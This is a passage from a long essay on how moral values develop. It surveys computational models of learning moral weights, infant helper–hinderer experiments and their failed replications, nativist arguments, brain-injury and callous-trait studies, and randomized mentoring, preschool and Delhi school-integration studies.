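Children also learn from people who are not trying to teach them. If they see their mother lend money to her brother but refuse a neighbour, they may draw conclusions about who matters. Adults can take on another person's preferences too. According to *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, people who learn about someone else's dislike of *advantageous inequality* (being better off than others) quickly acquire it themselves, even though people rarely enforce fairness when the unfairness benefits them. Other researchers have found that people can adopt a stranger's taste for punishment.

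Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, offer a detailed account of how a child could acquire other people's moral weights. They start with a formula for how much an agent i values a state of the world s:

U¹ᵢ(s) = (1 − γᵢ) U⁰ᵢ(s) + γᵢ Σ αᵢⱼ U⁰ⱼ(s), summed over every other agent j

U⁰ is the welfare that each agent personally gets. The number γᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much agent i cares about others compared with herself, and αᵢⱼ is the weight she gives to a particular person j. Nobody could learn a separate weight for everyone alive, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues derive these weights from general principles:

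αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σ wᵢᵖ fᵖ(i, j), summed over every principle p

Each principle concerns a kind of relationship, such as being kin, belonging to the same group, having exchanged favours or simply being a person. The function fᵖ(i, j) is 1 if the relationship holds between i and j, and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢᵖ is how much the principle matters to i, and φᵢⱼ stands for any feelings i has about j that her principles don't explain. γᵢ is 1 minus the weight i gives her own welfare.

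Suppose that Eva puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin and 0.2 on people in general. Then γ is 0.5, her sister counts for 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and a stranger counts for 0.2. She can either give her sister 4 units of welfare or give a stranger 8:

sister: 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.0

stranger: 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = 0.8

Eva helps her sister. If she put a weight of 0.1 on kin and 0.4 on people in general, her sister would still count for 0.5, but the stranger's 8 units would be worth 3.2 to her, and she would help the stranger.

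A child who watches Eva can infer Eva's weights from her choices. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model this as *Bayesian inference*, in which the child considers many possible sets of weights and shifts belief toward those that make Eva's choices likely. The inference is *hierarchical* because the child also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so learning about Eva also changes the child's beliefs about Eva's neighbours. The child has to assume that Eva usually chooses what she values most, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

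In simulations with 20 agents in two groups, learners mostly saw the behaviour of their own kin and group. They quickly inferred those agents' weights but remained very uncertain about the other group's.

A child may know what Eva values without valuing it herself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore give learners *meta-values*, which are preferences about which values to hold. The meta-value they call *external alignment* is a wish to have values close to those of the people one values. For example, suppose that a girl gives her mother a weight of 0.9 and a neighbour 0.3. Her mother puts 0.1 on people in general, and the neighbour puts 0.5 on them. The girl's best compromise is a weighted average:

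(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.2

If she were more attached to her mother, she would move closer to 0.1. The process then repeats, because her new weights also change how much she values other people, and therefore whose values she wants to share.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose *internal alignment* to explain how someone can come to care about people whom nobody around them cares about, which averaging cannot explain. In internal alignment, people adjust their principles to fit their feelings about individuals. In one example, a homophobic father discovers that his own child is gay. He can resolve the conflict by putting less weight on his group and more on people in general, though he could also make an exception for his child, or love the child less. Internal alignment can also make people care about fewer others. A crime victim who comes to hate the criminal may put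 less weight on the criminal's whole group.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used their model to simulate moral change in a society whose members cared mainly about their kin and their own group. In each generation, some people formed an attachment to somebody chosen at random. When 5% of people did so, values hardly changed. When 25% did, people gave most of their weight to impartial principles after three generations. But when people tended to form attachments to those they already met often, impartial values took around ten generations to overtake parochial ones, even at 25%. Without internal alignment, there was little or no change in any of these cases.

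In this model, a person's moral weights can change even if nobody ever rewards or punishes her, and whom she gets to know may matter more than any other experience. But she needs several innate dispositions to learn this way. She must be inclined to give other people's welfare some weight, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat as part of a universal human core. She must also become attached to a caregiver, want to share the values of people she loves, and want her principles to fit her feelings. The researchers leave open whether people are born sensitive to principles such as reciprocity or learn them from something more abstract.

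### Learning whether kindness pays

People can also learn from how their moral choices turn out. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, ran four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. Participants faced realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other, and they saw the consequences of each decision before the next dilemma. Over 13 choices, they shifted toward whichever approach had produced better consequences. Many seemed to learn how far to trust rules or cost–benefit reasoning in general.

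Participants had to use values they already held to judge which consequences were better. The experiments therefore suggest that people with the same reward function can also come to disagree because they have seen different consequences. For example, two sisters may disagree about whether a kind lie is ever right because one has seen such lies spare people pain and the other has seen them discovered.

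In *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026) make the more radical proposal that people can learn from outcomes how much others matter. In their theory, when someone takes another person's welfare into account and the result is better than she expected, she increases the moral weight she gives to that kind of person, and she lowers it when the result is worse than expected.

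Suppose a market trader gives strangers a weight of 0.2. The weight rises by 0.02 for each unit she earns above what she expected, and falls by 0.02 for each unit below. She warns a customer that a jug is cracked, expecting to earn nothing, but the customer is grateful and buys other things, so she earns 4 units and the weight rises to 0.28. Next she lets a stranger take a bowl and pay later, expecting to earn 3 units. He never comes back, so the weight falls to 0.22.

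The researchers simulated agents in market environments, which reward cooperation with strangers, and in non-market environments, which reward exploiting them. They report that the mechanism can explain two patterns in real data. Small-scale societies differ in how much people give to a stranger in the *dictator game*, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, and 188 Italian municipalities differ in how often people post a lost letter they find.

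*How Markets Teach Us to Care about Strangers* (Spiteri, 2026) also cites laboratory experiments by Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand. They put some participants in an environment where cooperation benefited them and others in one where it didn't. The first group became more generous, and the effect carried over to new situations with new people.

The trader may have learned only that honesty is good for business. Her concern for strangers would then be another forecast of what benefits her, and it should fade wherever honesty earns her nothing. Spiteri points out that people in market societies are more generous even when they have nothing to gain. A change in their moral weights would explain this, but so would a habit that one anonymous game is too short to break. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test whether the generosity lasts over many occasions when it brings no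 return.

It is also unclear why the trader's moral weight on strangers would keep rising. Once she expects honest dealing to go well, it no longer surprises her, and a learner who updates only on surprises stops changing. The weight should then level off at a value that depends on how pessimistic she was at the start. Spiteri says markets produce more small positive surprises on average, but an experienced trader should get fewer of them than a beginner.

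The models predict different outcomes for a girl who follows her generous mother's example and keeps getting cheated. If she learns from payoffs, she should come to care less about strangers. If she learns by external alignment, she should go on caring about them, because she has inferred that they matter to her mother, whom she loves. If she has internalised her caregiver's rewards, whether she goes on caring depends on whether her mother praised her for being generous. A study that recorded what parents did, what they praised and how things turned out for their children could begin to separate these mechanisms, if those three factors did not always go together.

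### What a general-purpose learner would need

The philosopher Peter Railton argues in *Moral Learning* (2017) that people come to understand morality through the same processes they use to learn about the physical world. They form expectations, notice when these fail, and build models of what causes what. He compares this to how a rat learns a maze. The rat's brain forms a map, and when the rat rests, activity in the map traces out possible paths, including shortcuts the rat has never taken. Similarly, a person can imagine how an action would affect someone else and come to disapprove of it, even if she has never seen anyone punish or condemn it.

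Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learners can value anything a caregiver rewards, so different caregivers will produce different values. Railton, however, thinks that people can learn things their community does not believe, and even form new moral concepts. His view suggests that if people everywhere are building models of the same facts about what helps and harms people, more experience might make their values more alike. This would apply only to the parts of morality that concern harm and benefit, and it would require people to imagine the suffering of outsiders as readily as that of their friends, which they may have little reason to do.

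Railton says that the answer to "nature vs. nurture" is always both, because any learner needs default expectations and a capacity for reinforcement learning before it receives any data. He doubts only that people also need extensive innate knowledge.

But a person can have a good model of other people's pain without being moral, as a skilled torturer does. Something must also make the imagined pain feel bad. Railton follows the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that sympathy does this by giving us a simulated experience of what others go through. If sympathy does this without being learned, it is part of the innate reward function, even if everything else in Railton's account is general-purpose learning.

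### What a simulation can show

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learners all start with the same innate reward function, so any lasting difference in what they value would have to come from the only other sources in the simulation, which are their caregivers, the grids they encountered and chance. This supports the idea that experience could lead people with the same starting point to such different values. We can't infer from it how much of the variation among real people arises this way, since real people do not all start out the same.

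*A computational theory of learning moral weights* claims only that its mechanism is sufficient to explain the patterns in dictator games and lost letters. The patterns could also arise because people who are already generous to strangers find it easier to trade with them, or because reliable courts encourage both trade and generosity. A simulation in which markets come first could reproduce the patterns even if one of these explanations were true, so matching real data is only limited evidence for the mechanism.

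The same problem arises with a single child. The girl with the sweets expected a reward of 0.67 from sharing after her parents had praised her five times. Suppose that a boy of the same age expects only 0.36. Perhaps he has the same learning rate of 0.2, but his parents have praised him only twice:

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

Or perhaps they have praised him five times and he was born with a learning rate of 0.085:

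1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 0.36

He might also enjoy approval less by nature. The same learning rule fits his behaviour in each case, so to find out whether he differs from the girl because of his experience, researchers have to count how often his parents praised him.

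## Which parts of moral motivation come before learning?

The boy who expects little from sharing may enjoy approval less than the girl does, and may have done so from birth. Learning can't begin without some innate liking of this kind, so psychologists have tried to find out what children start with. Some study infants, who have had little time to learn. Others study children who are less affected than most by an ordinary upbringing, because of a brain injury or an unusual temperament.

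### The helper and the hinderer

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) had babies of 6 and 10 months watch a short puppet show. A shape with eyes, the climber, tried to get up a steep hill and kept failing. In some scenes a triangle then pushed it to the top, and in others a square pushed it back down. The experimenters then offered the babies the triangle and the square. Fourteen of the 16 older babies and all 12 of the younger ones reached for the shape that had helped the climber (Medical Xpress, 2007).

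If babies reached at random, 14 or more out of 16 would choose the helper in about one of every 480 experiments, and 12 out of 12 would do so in one of every 4,096. Luck alone is a poor explanation of these counts, but the babies could have been responding to something other than the helping.

In a second experiment, Hamlin and her colleagues ruled out another explanation, that the babies simply preferred one direction of movement. In a third, babies chose the helper over a neutral character and the neutral character over the hinderer, so they seem to have both liked the helper and disliked the hinderer. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, the researchers argue that these evaluations have one crucial component of genuine moral judgments, because the babies were judging strangers whose actions had not affected them. They did not claim that babies have a full morality.

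Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber in the videos of the show bounced when it reached the top, so babies may like any character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that compared the effects of bouncing and a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze. She concluded that babies prefer the helper when the climber looks toward its goal, presumably because the gaze shows what the climber is trying to do.

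Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to replicate a related study in which 75% of 9-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another puppet open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill scene using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Buon, Jacob and colleagues (2014), in *Friend or Foe?*, did find a preference with a different scene. Their 10-month-olds preferred someone who comforted a person and harmed an object to someone who did the reverse, although both made the same bodily movements.

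### The replication in 37 laboratories

The largest test so far is ManyBabies 4, which Hamlin helped to run. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, registered their methods in advance, tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 of them in the analysis. Among infants who watched the climber, 49.34% preferred the helper, and among those who watched characters push an inanimate object up or down the hill, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other.

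If about half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error on the 49.34% is about six percentage points either way. The result is therefore consistent with a slight preference, but not with one close to 14 in 16, at least with this version of the show.

In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), the developmental psychologist Michael Frank considers two explanations for why the study did not reproduce the original result. The original result may have been a false positive or the product of a confound, or the videos in ManyBabies 4 may have been a poor choice. The study tested many babies but used only one set of videos, and some people have suggested that the action was too fast. In other large collaborations, results have varied a lot with the procedure and much less with the population tested. Frank wants to keep both explanations open, though he admits that the second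 is not very comforting, since it would mean that many experts worked together to design a way of eliciting the effect and failed.

More recent evidence gives some support to Frank's second explanation. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that tested 141 infants over Zoom. The infants watched recorded shows in which one puppet dropped its ball and another either gave it back or took it away. They looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered, so using video does not seem to eliminate the preference. But the evidence for a preference was mixed when a puppet acted out of character once after four consistent acts, and the infants showed no preference when the out-of-character act came first. Woo and colleagues also point to meta-analyses in which the overall preference for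 prosocial characters remains when the failed replications are included. Such meta-analyses tend to exaggerate effects because researchers often leave null results unpublished, a problem ManyBabies 4 did not have.

Infants probably pay more attention to helpful characters in some circumstances, but nobody has a procedure that reliably makes them reach for one. Even a reliable preference could be learned. Hamlin (2013), in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, explains that an innate part of morality would emerge without specific experiences such as being helped or harmed, or seeing this happen to others. Adults help a 6-month-old many times a day, so she has already had such experiences. According to the podcast It's Innate, in *Episode 32*, Hamlin and others reported in 2025 that 5-day-olds prefer helping events to hindering ones. This result is more striking because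 newborns have had much less time to learn. But it needs independent replication, and a newborn may look longer at a scene without approving of it.

An infant who reaches for the helper may just want someone useful nearby. She would then be forecasting benefits to herself, as Mira might have forecast trouble, and might not find helping itself rewarding. But the preference could still affect what she learns later. In 2007 Hamlin suggested that infants who spend more time with positive people "might get a different set of learning inputs", as Catharine Paddock reported in Medical News Today.

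### Do children know more than anyone teaches them?

Nativists, who think that important parts of morality are innate, also appeal to what older children know. The philosopher Susan Dwyer and the legal scholar John Mikhail borrow an argument from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that children know more grammar than the sentences they hear could teach them. *Cultivating conscience* notes that children of 3 and 4 consistently judge hitting another child to be wrong in different contexts. According to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, experiments have found that children between 3 and 5 can tell intended from accidental harm if the story makes the intentions obvious. The psychologist Jean Piaget had thought that children could not put a person's intentions first until they were 7 or 9. Few parents explain any of this. They say "don't hit your brother",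 and the child somehow works out what else the rule covers and which accidents it excuses.

The rules a child hears are compatible with many conclusions about conduct they don't mention. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues study how adults and children use *closure principles* to judge such conduct. For example, a child might assume that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed. One of Mikhail's co-authors, the philosopher Shaun Nichols, thinks general-purpose learning can explain most of what nativists attribute to a moral grammar. So researchers on both sides accept that children go beyond what adults tell them, but they disagree about whether this requires innate principles specific to morality.

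Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that children can rely on the *size principle*, which psychologists already use to explain how children learn words. A child who hears "dog" only when she sees a dalmatian, however many times this happens, has reason to think the word means dalmatians, because otherwise someone would probably have used it for a poodle by now. The same reasoning works for rules. Suppose that a boy at a new nursery wants to know the rule about toys on the stairs. It may be *act-based* and forbid only putting toys there. Or it may also forbid leaving toys there that someone else put down. Say that the narrow rule covers 10 kinds of conduct and the broad rule covers 20, and that each kind is equally likely to come up. The boy then sees the staff scold three children, all of whom put toys on the stairs themselves. The probability of seeing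 three particular violations of this kind is

narrow rule: (1/10)³ = 0.001

broad rule: (1/20)³ = 0.000125

The narrow rule makes what he saw eight times as likely as the other rule does. If he began by thinking the two rules equally plausible, he should now be 89% sure of the narrow one, although nobody has told him that he may walk past other people's toys. This inference assumes that the staff would scold either kind of violation if they saw it. If they are less likely to notice when a child walks past a toy, he will draw the wrong conclusion.

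In one experiment, Nichols and colleagues showed people a single sample violation of a rule, in which someone intentionally caused the forbidden outcome. From this one example, people inferred that the rule was act-based. By the arithmetic above, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so people seem to have expected an act-based rule before they saw any evidence. This could be an innate bias. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest instead that people have formed an *overhypothesis*, a general belief about what rules tend to be like, because most of the rules they have learned are act-based. If 18 of the 20 rules a person knows are act-based, she might start with odds of 9 to 1, which a single example would raise to 18 to 1, or about 95%.

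The single-example experiment fits both a learned overhypothesis and an innate bias, since the participants had been learning rules for years. But if a child grew up with rules that mostly forbid allowing bad outcomes as well as causing them, an overhypothesis should change to fit those rules, while an innate bias should persist, at least for a while.

Other critics of nativism focus on how rules come to carry emotional force. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that children come to feel bad about forbidden acts because parents punish those acts or withdraw affection. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes attributes much of people's capacity to follow norms to general learning and culture. Both proposals still rely on innate feelings, such as a dislike of losing a parent's affection.

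Nichols's account also has an innate part. In *Rational Rules*, he argues that learning a rule in its basic form automatically brings some motivation to follow it, because humans have a general disposition to follow rules. If he is right, people may learn the content of their morality from experience, but some of the reward for conforming may be innate. A child in a vegetarian household would then need to learn the rule against eating meat, but not the discomfort of breaking a rule.

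Even if the nativists are right, their view would explain little about why people differ. Chomsky thought that all children are born with the same universal grammar, yet a child grows up speaking Japanese or Portuguese depending on what she hears. Likewise, Dwyer and Mikhail could be right about an innate moral grammar even if nearly all the differences between people's moral rules come from experience.

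### When the injury comes first

A moral upbringing may also fail because the child's brain is damaged. In 1999 Anderson and colleagues described two people who had injured the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region low in the front of the brain, in early childhood. At 20 and 23 they lacked empathy and behaved amorally, according to *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*.

People with early brain damage tend to have milder cognitive problems than people injured later, but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) argued that the risk depends on the person's stage of development when injured as well as on the location of the injury. In their small group of patients, those injured early were more willing to endorse breaking a moral rule for selfish gain than those with similar injuries from adulthood.

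If people needed this region only to act on values they already had, the age at which they injured it should matter less. The results make more sense if the region also helps children acquire moral values, so that an adult who injures it has already learned much of what an injured child never will. Parents may keep trying to teach an injured child, but *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that attempts to correct such patients' behaviour repeatedly fail, and that the patients are insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions. In terms of the rule for the girl with the sweets, the patients receive praise and blame, but their expectation w barely changes. We can't tell from this whether praise is no longer rewarding to them or whether they have stopped learning from it.

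The evidence is thin. Two patients are not enough to estimate how often early damage has these effects, and doctors are more likely to write up a child who grows into a troubled adult than one who does well. Some deficits also take years to show. The case report *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* attributes the delay to the greater social demands of adult life and to the fact that the brain has to mature before the symptoms appear in full. A researcher who examines a child soon after the injury could miss them. Still, these cases make it hard to believe that data alone determine what a person comes to value.

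### Children who respond weakly to distress

Some children with no known injury show little reaction when others are hurt and little guilt when they caused the hurt. Psychologists call these *callous-unemotional traits*. Researchers see them as a childhood counterpart of the emotional side of adult psychopathy and link them to severe and lasting antisocial behaviour (Dotterer, Burt and colleagues, 2021, *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*).

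When parents raise their biological children, it is hard to separate the effects of genes from those of parenting. Dotterer and colleagues studied 550 adolescent twins and found that parents with callous traits were harsher and less warm, and that their children were more callous. The children could have inherited these traits, learned them from cold parents, or both.

Adoption studies help separate inherited influences from upbringing, because the mother who raises the child did not provide the genes. Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 children whose adoptive families took them in within days of birth. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers observed how warm the adoptive mothers were and how often they responded positively to what the child did. Children whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months. But children whose adoptive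 mothers gave more positive reinforcement became less callous between 18 and 27 months, and the birth mother's history then mattered less, according to *Parental positive regard and expressed emotion*. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that the inherited risk disappeared at high levels of reinforcement.

A birth mother also carries her child, so some of what looks like genetic risk could come from conditions in the womb. The adoptive mother does not share the child's genes, but her influence is uncertain too. An affectionate toddler is easier to praise, so some of her reinforcement may have been a response to a child who was already becoming less callous.

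Another study of the same 561 children suggests one way the risk could pass from a birth mother to her child. Fearless birth mothers tended to have children who were fearless at 18 months and more callous at 27 months, and very positive adoptive parenting again reduced the risk, according to *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents*. A fearless child may care about other people but learn less from scolding than a timid child does, because scolding doesn't frighten her.

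Parents can make a difference even between children with identical genes. A survey of research on conduct problems, the *Annual Research Review*, cites a finding by Waller and colleagues that the identical twin who received less warmth from a parent tended to be more callous. Genes cannot explain this difference, but part of it may arise because parents find it harder to be warm to a callous child. Warmth could still plausibly have an effect. It may help a child form attachments and learn to recognise when someone is upset, as *Warmth and reciprocity with mothers, and young children's resilience* explains. Parents can also reward kind behaviour directly.

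### Shared and differing innate features

If all babies are born liking approval equally, that can't explain why Mira has a conscience about promises and Tom doesn't, even if Mira needed to like approval to acquire hers. The same applies to a universal preference for helpers. Hamlin makes the related point that cultural variation does not rule out innate capacities.

Innate features are an alternative to experience as an explanation of moral differences only if they vary from person to person. Studies of infants provide little evidence about such variation, because most of them measure what babies prefer on average. Where babies do differ, the differences may reflect what they have already learned. *Variability in social reasoning* links some differences in how infants understand other people's goals to how secure their attachment is, which depends at least partly on how their parents have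 treated them.

The adoption studies provide better evidence that inborn differences exist, though they concern toddlers at unusual risk and do not tell us how much such differences matter among ordinary adults. They also suggest how inborn differences and experience could interact. Suppose that Ida gets a reward of 1 from seeing a crying playmate cheer up, while Jon, who was born with less sympathy, gets only 0.3. Each comforts a playmate five times and learns at the same rate as the girl with the sweets. They will then expect

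Ida: 0.67 × 1 = 0.67

Jon: 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.20

Now suppose both children have mothers who praise them warmly each time, which adds 0.7 to the reward. If the rewards add up, both children will expect more from comforting, but the gap between them will stay at 0.47. For the gap to close, as the gap linked to inherited risk did in the most encouraging adoptive homes, praise has to add more to Jon's reward than to Ida's. This would happen if, for example, a toddler could not get a reward above 1 from a single act. Then both children would expect 0.67 and would look equally kind to an observer.

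Jon's sympathy has not changed, though. If his mother stops praising him, his reward will fall back to 0.3 and his expectation will drift down toward it, while Ida's keeps rising toward 1. He will remain as kind as Ida only if he has internalised his mother's praise by then, or if comforting people has made him care more about how they feel. We can't tell from Hyde and colleagues' results at 27 months which children had changed in either of these ways, because most of the mothers were presumably still praising them.

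## Does a different upbringing produce different moral preferences?

Children often share their parents' moral views, and it is natural to conclude that they learned them at home. Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues (2019), in *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers*, gave 56 German children between 3 and 6 and their mothers the same five dilemmas. These were gentle versions of the trolley problem, in which philosophers ask whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. In one of them, a ball is rolling toward five children, and somebody can redirect it so that it hurts a single child instead. Children agreed with their own mothers 71.1% of the time. When the researchers paired children with mothers at random, a thousand times over, agreement averaged 57.5%. Over five dilemmas, the difference comes to

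5 × (0.711 − 0.575) ≈ 0.7 more shared answers

A gap this large would hardly ever arise by chance in a sample this size. But the mothers also passed on their genes, and Dworazik and colleagues acknowledge that genes, socialisation or both could explain the resemblance. Older children did not agree with their mothers more than younger children did, as they might if children absorbed their mothers' views gradually, though three years is a short span and 56 pairs is a small sample. The children's views also differed from their mothers' views. More than a third of the children would let the ball hurt a child to save a pile of toys, but only two of the mothers would.

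Like adoption, a lottery can separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes.

### A mentor for a year

Kosse, Deckers and colleagues ran such a lottery in Bonn and Cologne, described in *The Formation of Prosociality* (2018; journal version 2020). They recruited 590 families with a child of primary-school age in which income was low, neither parent had qualified for university, or one parent was raising the child alone. They picked 212 of the families at random and offered each child a mentor. The mentors, mostly university students, volunteered to spend an afternoon a week with a child, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking. About three-quarters of the children offered a mentor got one, and a typical pair spent 92 hours together over nine months.

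The researchers gave each child a combined score for generosity, trust and everyday kindness. Just after the programme, children who had been offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical child is from the average). Two years later the difference was still 0.22. Children from poorer homes who were not offered a mentor scored 0.23 below children from better-off homes, so the offer was enough to close that gap.

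The combined score mixes beliefs with values. Trust rose by 0.24 standard deviations, but a child who comes to think that strangers mean well has learned something about strangers, and may value their welfare no more than before. Mothers' ratings of their children's everyday kindness rose by only 0.11, which could easily be chance. The closest measure of moral weight is the dictator games, in which children divided "stars", which they could exchange for toys, with a child they would never meet. Giving there rose by 0.20 standard deviations. Children gave away 39% of their stars on average, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points, so the programme's effect was about

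0.20 × 15.6 ≈ 3 percentage points

Children who give away more stars after a year with a mentor may care more about other children. But they may only have learned that adults expect them to share, or become keener to look generous. Kosse and colleagues made it harder for the children to impress people they knew. Their mothers were in the room but could not see them, the interviewers did not know who had been offered a mentor, and nobody mentioned the programme. The recipient was an anonymous child who could not repay them. But an adult still ran the games with each child, and children may also want a stranger to think well of them. The design does not separate caring about the other child from having learned a rule about sharing.

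The follow-up is weak evidence that the girl internalised a reward for sharing. If she had shared only because her mentor praised her for it, her generosity should have faded in the two years after the mentor left, as the forecast of praise does in the simple learning rule. Her generosity mostly lasted, but becoming more generous may also have helped her make friends who thanked her for it, and their thanks could have maintained a habit that would otherwise have faded.

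Another clue is whom the programme helped most. Its estimated effect was about 0.30 for a child whose mother had an average prosociality score, and it rose by 0.21 for each standard deviation by which the mother fell below that average. That gives

mother one standard deviation below average: 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51

mother one standard deviation above average: 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09

This pattern fits the external alignment in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, in which children move toward the values of the people they love. A very kind mentor differs more from an unkind mother than from a kind one, and so can change the child more. The programme also did not change children's patience or willingness to take risks, traits on which the mentors hardly differed from the mothers. Kosse and colleagues estimate statistically that about 40% of the effect came from time with a more prosocial adult and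 another 20% from more time spent talking, playing and doing things together. These shares are less certain than the main result, because the lottery decided only who was offered a mentor, not how kind the mentor was or what the pair did together.

### Generosity and fairness in Chicago

How much a person shares depends partly on how much she cares about others and partly on what she thinks a fair share is. A different upbringing might change her view of fairness without making her any less selfish. Cappelen, List and colleagues (2019) designed the experiments in *The Effect of Early Childhood Education on Social Preferences* to distinguish selfishness from views about fairness.

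The children lived in or near Chicago Heights, Illinois. When they were 3 or 4, a lottery put them in one of three groups. Some attended a free full-day preschool for nine months of the year. Others stayed at home while their parents took fortnightly classes in how to teach them, and could earn up to $7,000 a year for attendance, homework and the child's test results. A control group got neither. About three and a half years after the programmes began, when the children were 6 to 8, the researchers tested 302 of them: 84 from the preschool, 89 from the parenting programme and 129 controls.

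Cappelen and colleagues describe how much a child values a division as

V = y − β(y − m)² − α(X − X_max)²

Here y is what she keeps, m is what she thinks it fair to keep, X is the total that the children receive between them, and X_max is the most they could have received. The number β is how much unfairness bothers her, and α is how much waste bothers her. In the first game, the child divided ten coins with another child who had done the same small job. Nothing could go to waste, so the last term is zero, and her best choice is to keep

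y = m + 1/(2β)

Suppose she thinks 5 coins each is fair. If β is 0.5, she will keep 6 coins, and if β is 0.25, she will keep 7. So if children agree that an equal split is fair but keep different amounts, they differ in how much they care about fairness relative to their own gain.

Neither programme changed how many coins the children gave away. On average they gave away 42%, and children from each programme gave very slightly less than the control group.

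In the other three games the child divided stickers between two strangers and got nothing herself, so selfishness could not influence her choice. One game offered either 2 stickers for each stranger or 1 for one and 6 for the other. The equal option wastes 3 of the 7 possible stickers, which costs 9α in the formula. The unequal option leaves each stranger 2.5 stickers away from half of seven, which costs 6.25β. A child should therefore prefer the unequal option if

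β/α < 9/6.25 = 1.44

In the control group, 42% of children chose the unequal option, compared with 57% of those whose parents had taken the classes. Preschool had no clear effect on this choice, but it did seem to affect what children thought about inequality caused by luck. In one game, a coin toss gave one stranger ten stickers and another none, and the child could move the stickers between them as she liked. Control children left an average gap of 3.3 stickers between the two strangers, compared with 2.2 for preschool children.

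So the two programmes seem to have changed different things, but not moral weight. The preschool children might only have learned that adults like equal shares, since teachers spend much of the day telling children to take turns. If so, it is odd that they didn't also split their own coins more equally. Perhaps a rule is easier to follow when it doesn't mean giving up your own coins. Two-thirds of the children also already split the coins exactly in half, which left less room for improvement. The researchers suspect that children picked up how the adults around them settle disputes. As support, they note that preschool mainly affected children without siblings, who would have had less practice at home.

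These results are less secure than the German ones. With two programmes and four games there were eight comparisons with the control group, and the clearest had a p-value of 0.03. If neither programme did anything and the comparisons were independent, at least one result that strong would turn up in about a fifth of such trials:

1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22%

The lack of an effect on selfishness is also uncertain. I calculate from the group sizes that comparing 84 children with 129 gives a margin of error of about 0.27 standard deviations either way, so the comparison would more often than not miss an effect as small as the 0.20 in the German dictator games. Cappelen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference, that a year of attention from a volunteer makes a child more aware of kindness, whereas being in a classroom raises questions about who gets what.

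### Rich and poor pupils in Delhi

Classmates can also change what a child learns, even without a programme meant to make her kinder. In 2007 the government of Delhi ordered hundreds of private schools to reserve a fifth of their new places for children from poor households. Rao (2019), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, studied how this affected the rich children who would have attended those schools anyway. The order applied only to new admissions, so the younger year groups had poor classmates and the older ones had none. A few schools were exempt, and a few complied a year late. By comparing 2,362 pupils in different year groups at 17 elite schools, Rao could separate the effect of having poor classmates from the effects of age and school.

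Rich pupils with poor classmates were 13 percentage points more likely to give up two weekend afternoons to make greeting cards for a charity, from a base of 24%. In dictator games, they gave 44% (0.43 standard deviations) more to an anonymous poor child at another school. They also gave 24% more to other rich children.

That last result helps to rule out an explanation based on facts alone. A rich boy who gets to know a poor classmate may learn how much a few rupees matter to a poor family and then give more, as Bea did when she learned what her gift would achieve. But learning this would not make him more generous to rich children, whose circumstances he already knew. He seems to have changed his view of how to share in general, and most of the extra giving did come from pupils who now split the money in half. It is again hard to say whether he cares more about the other child or has adopted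 equal sharing as a rule.

Rao tested whether the increase in generosity came from personal contact with poor classmates or from teachers in mixed classrooms talking more about poverty and sharing. Ten of the schools put pupils into small study groups by the alphabetical order of their first names. About 90% of rich pupils whose names came next to a poor pupil's worked with a poor pupil, compared with 40% of other rich pupils. Pupils in the same classroom have the same teacher and hear the same lessons, so a difference in generosity between them suggests an effect of personal contact. Having a poor study partner accounted for 38% of the increase in generosity toward the poor. Rao thinks this understates the role of contact, because pupils also meet poor classmates outside their study groups.

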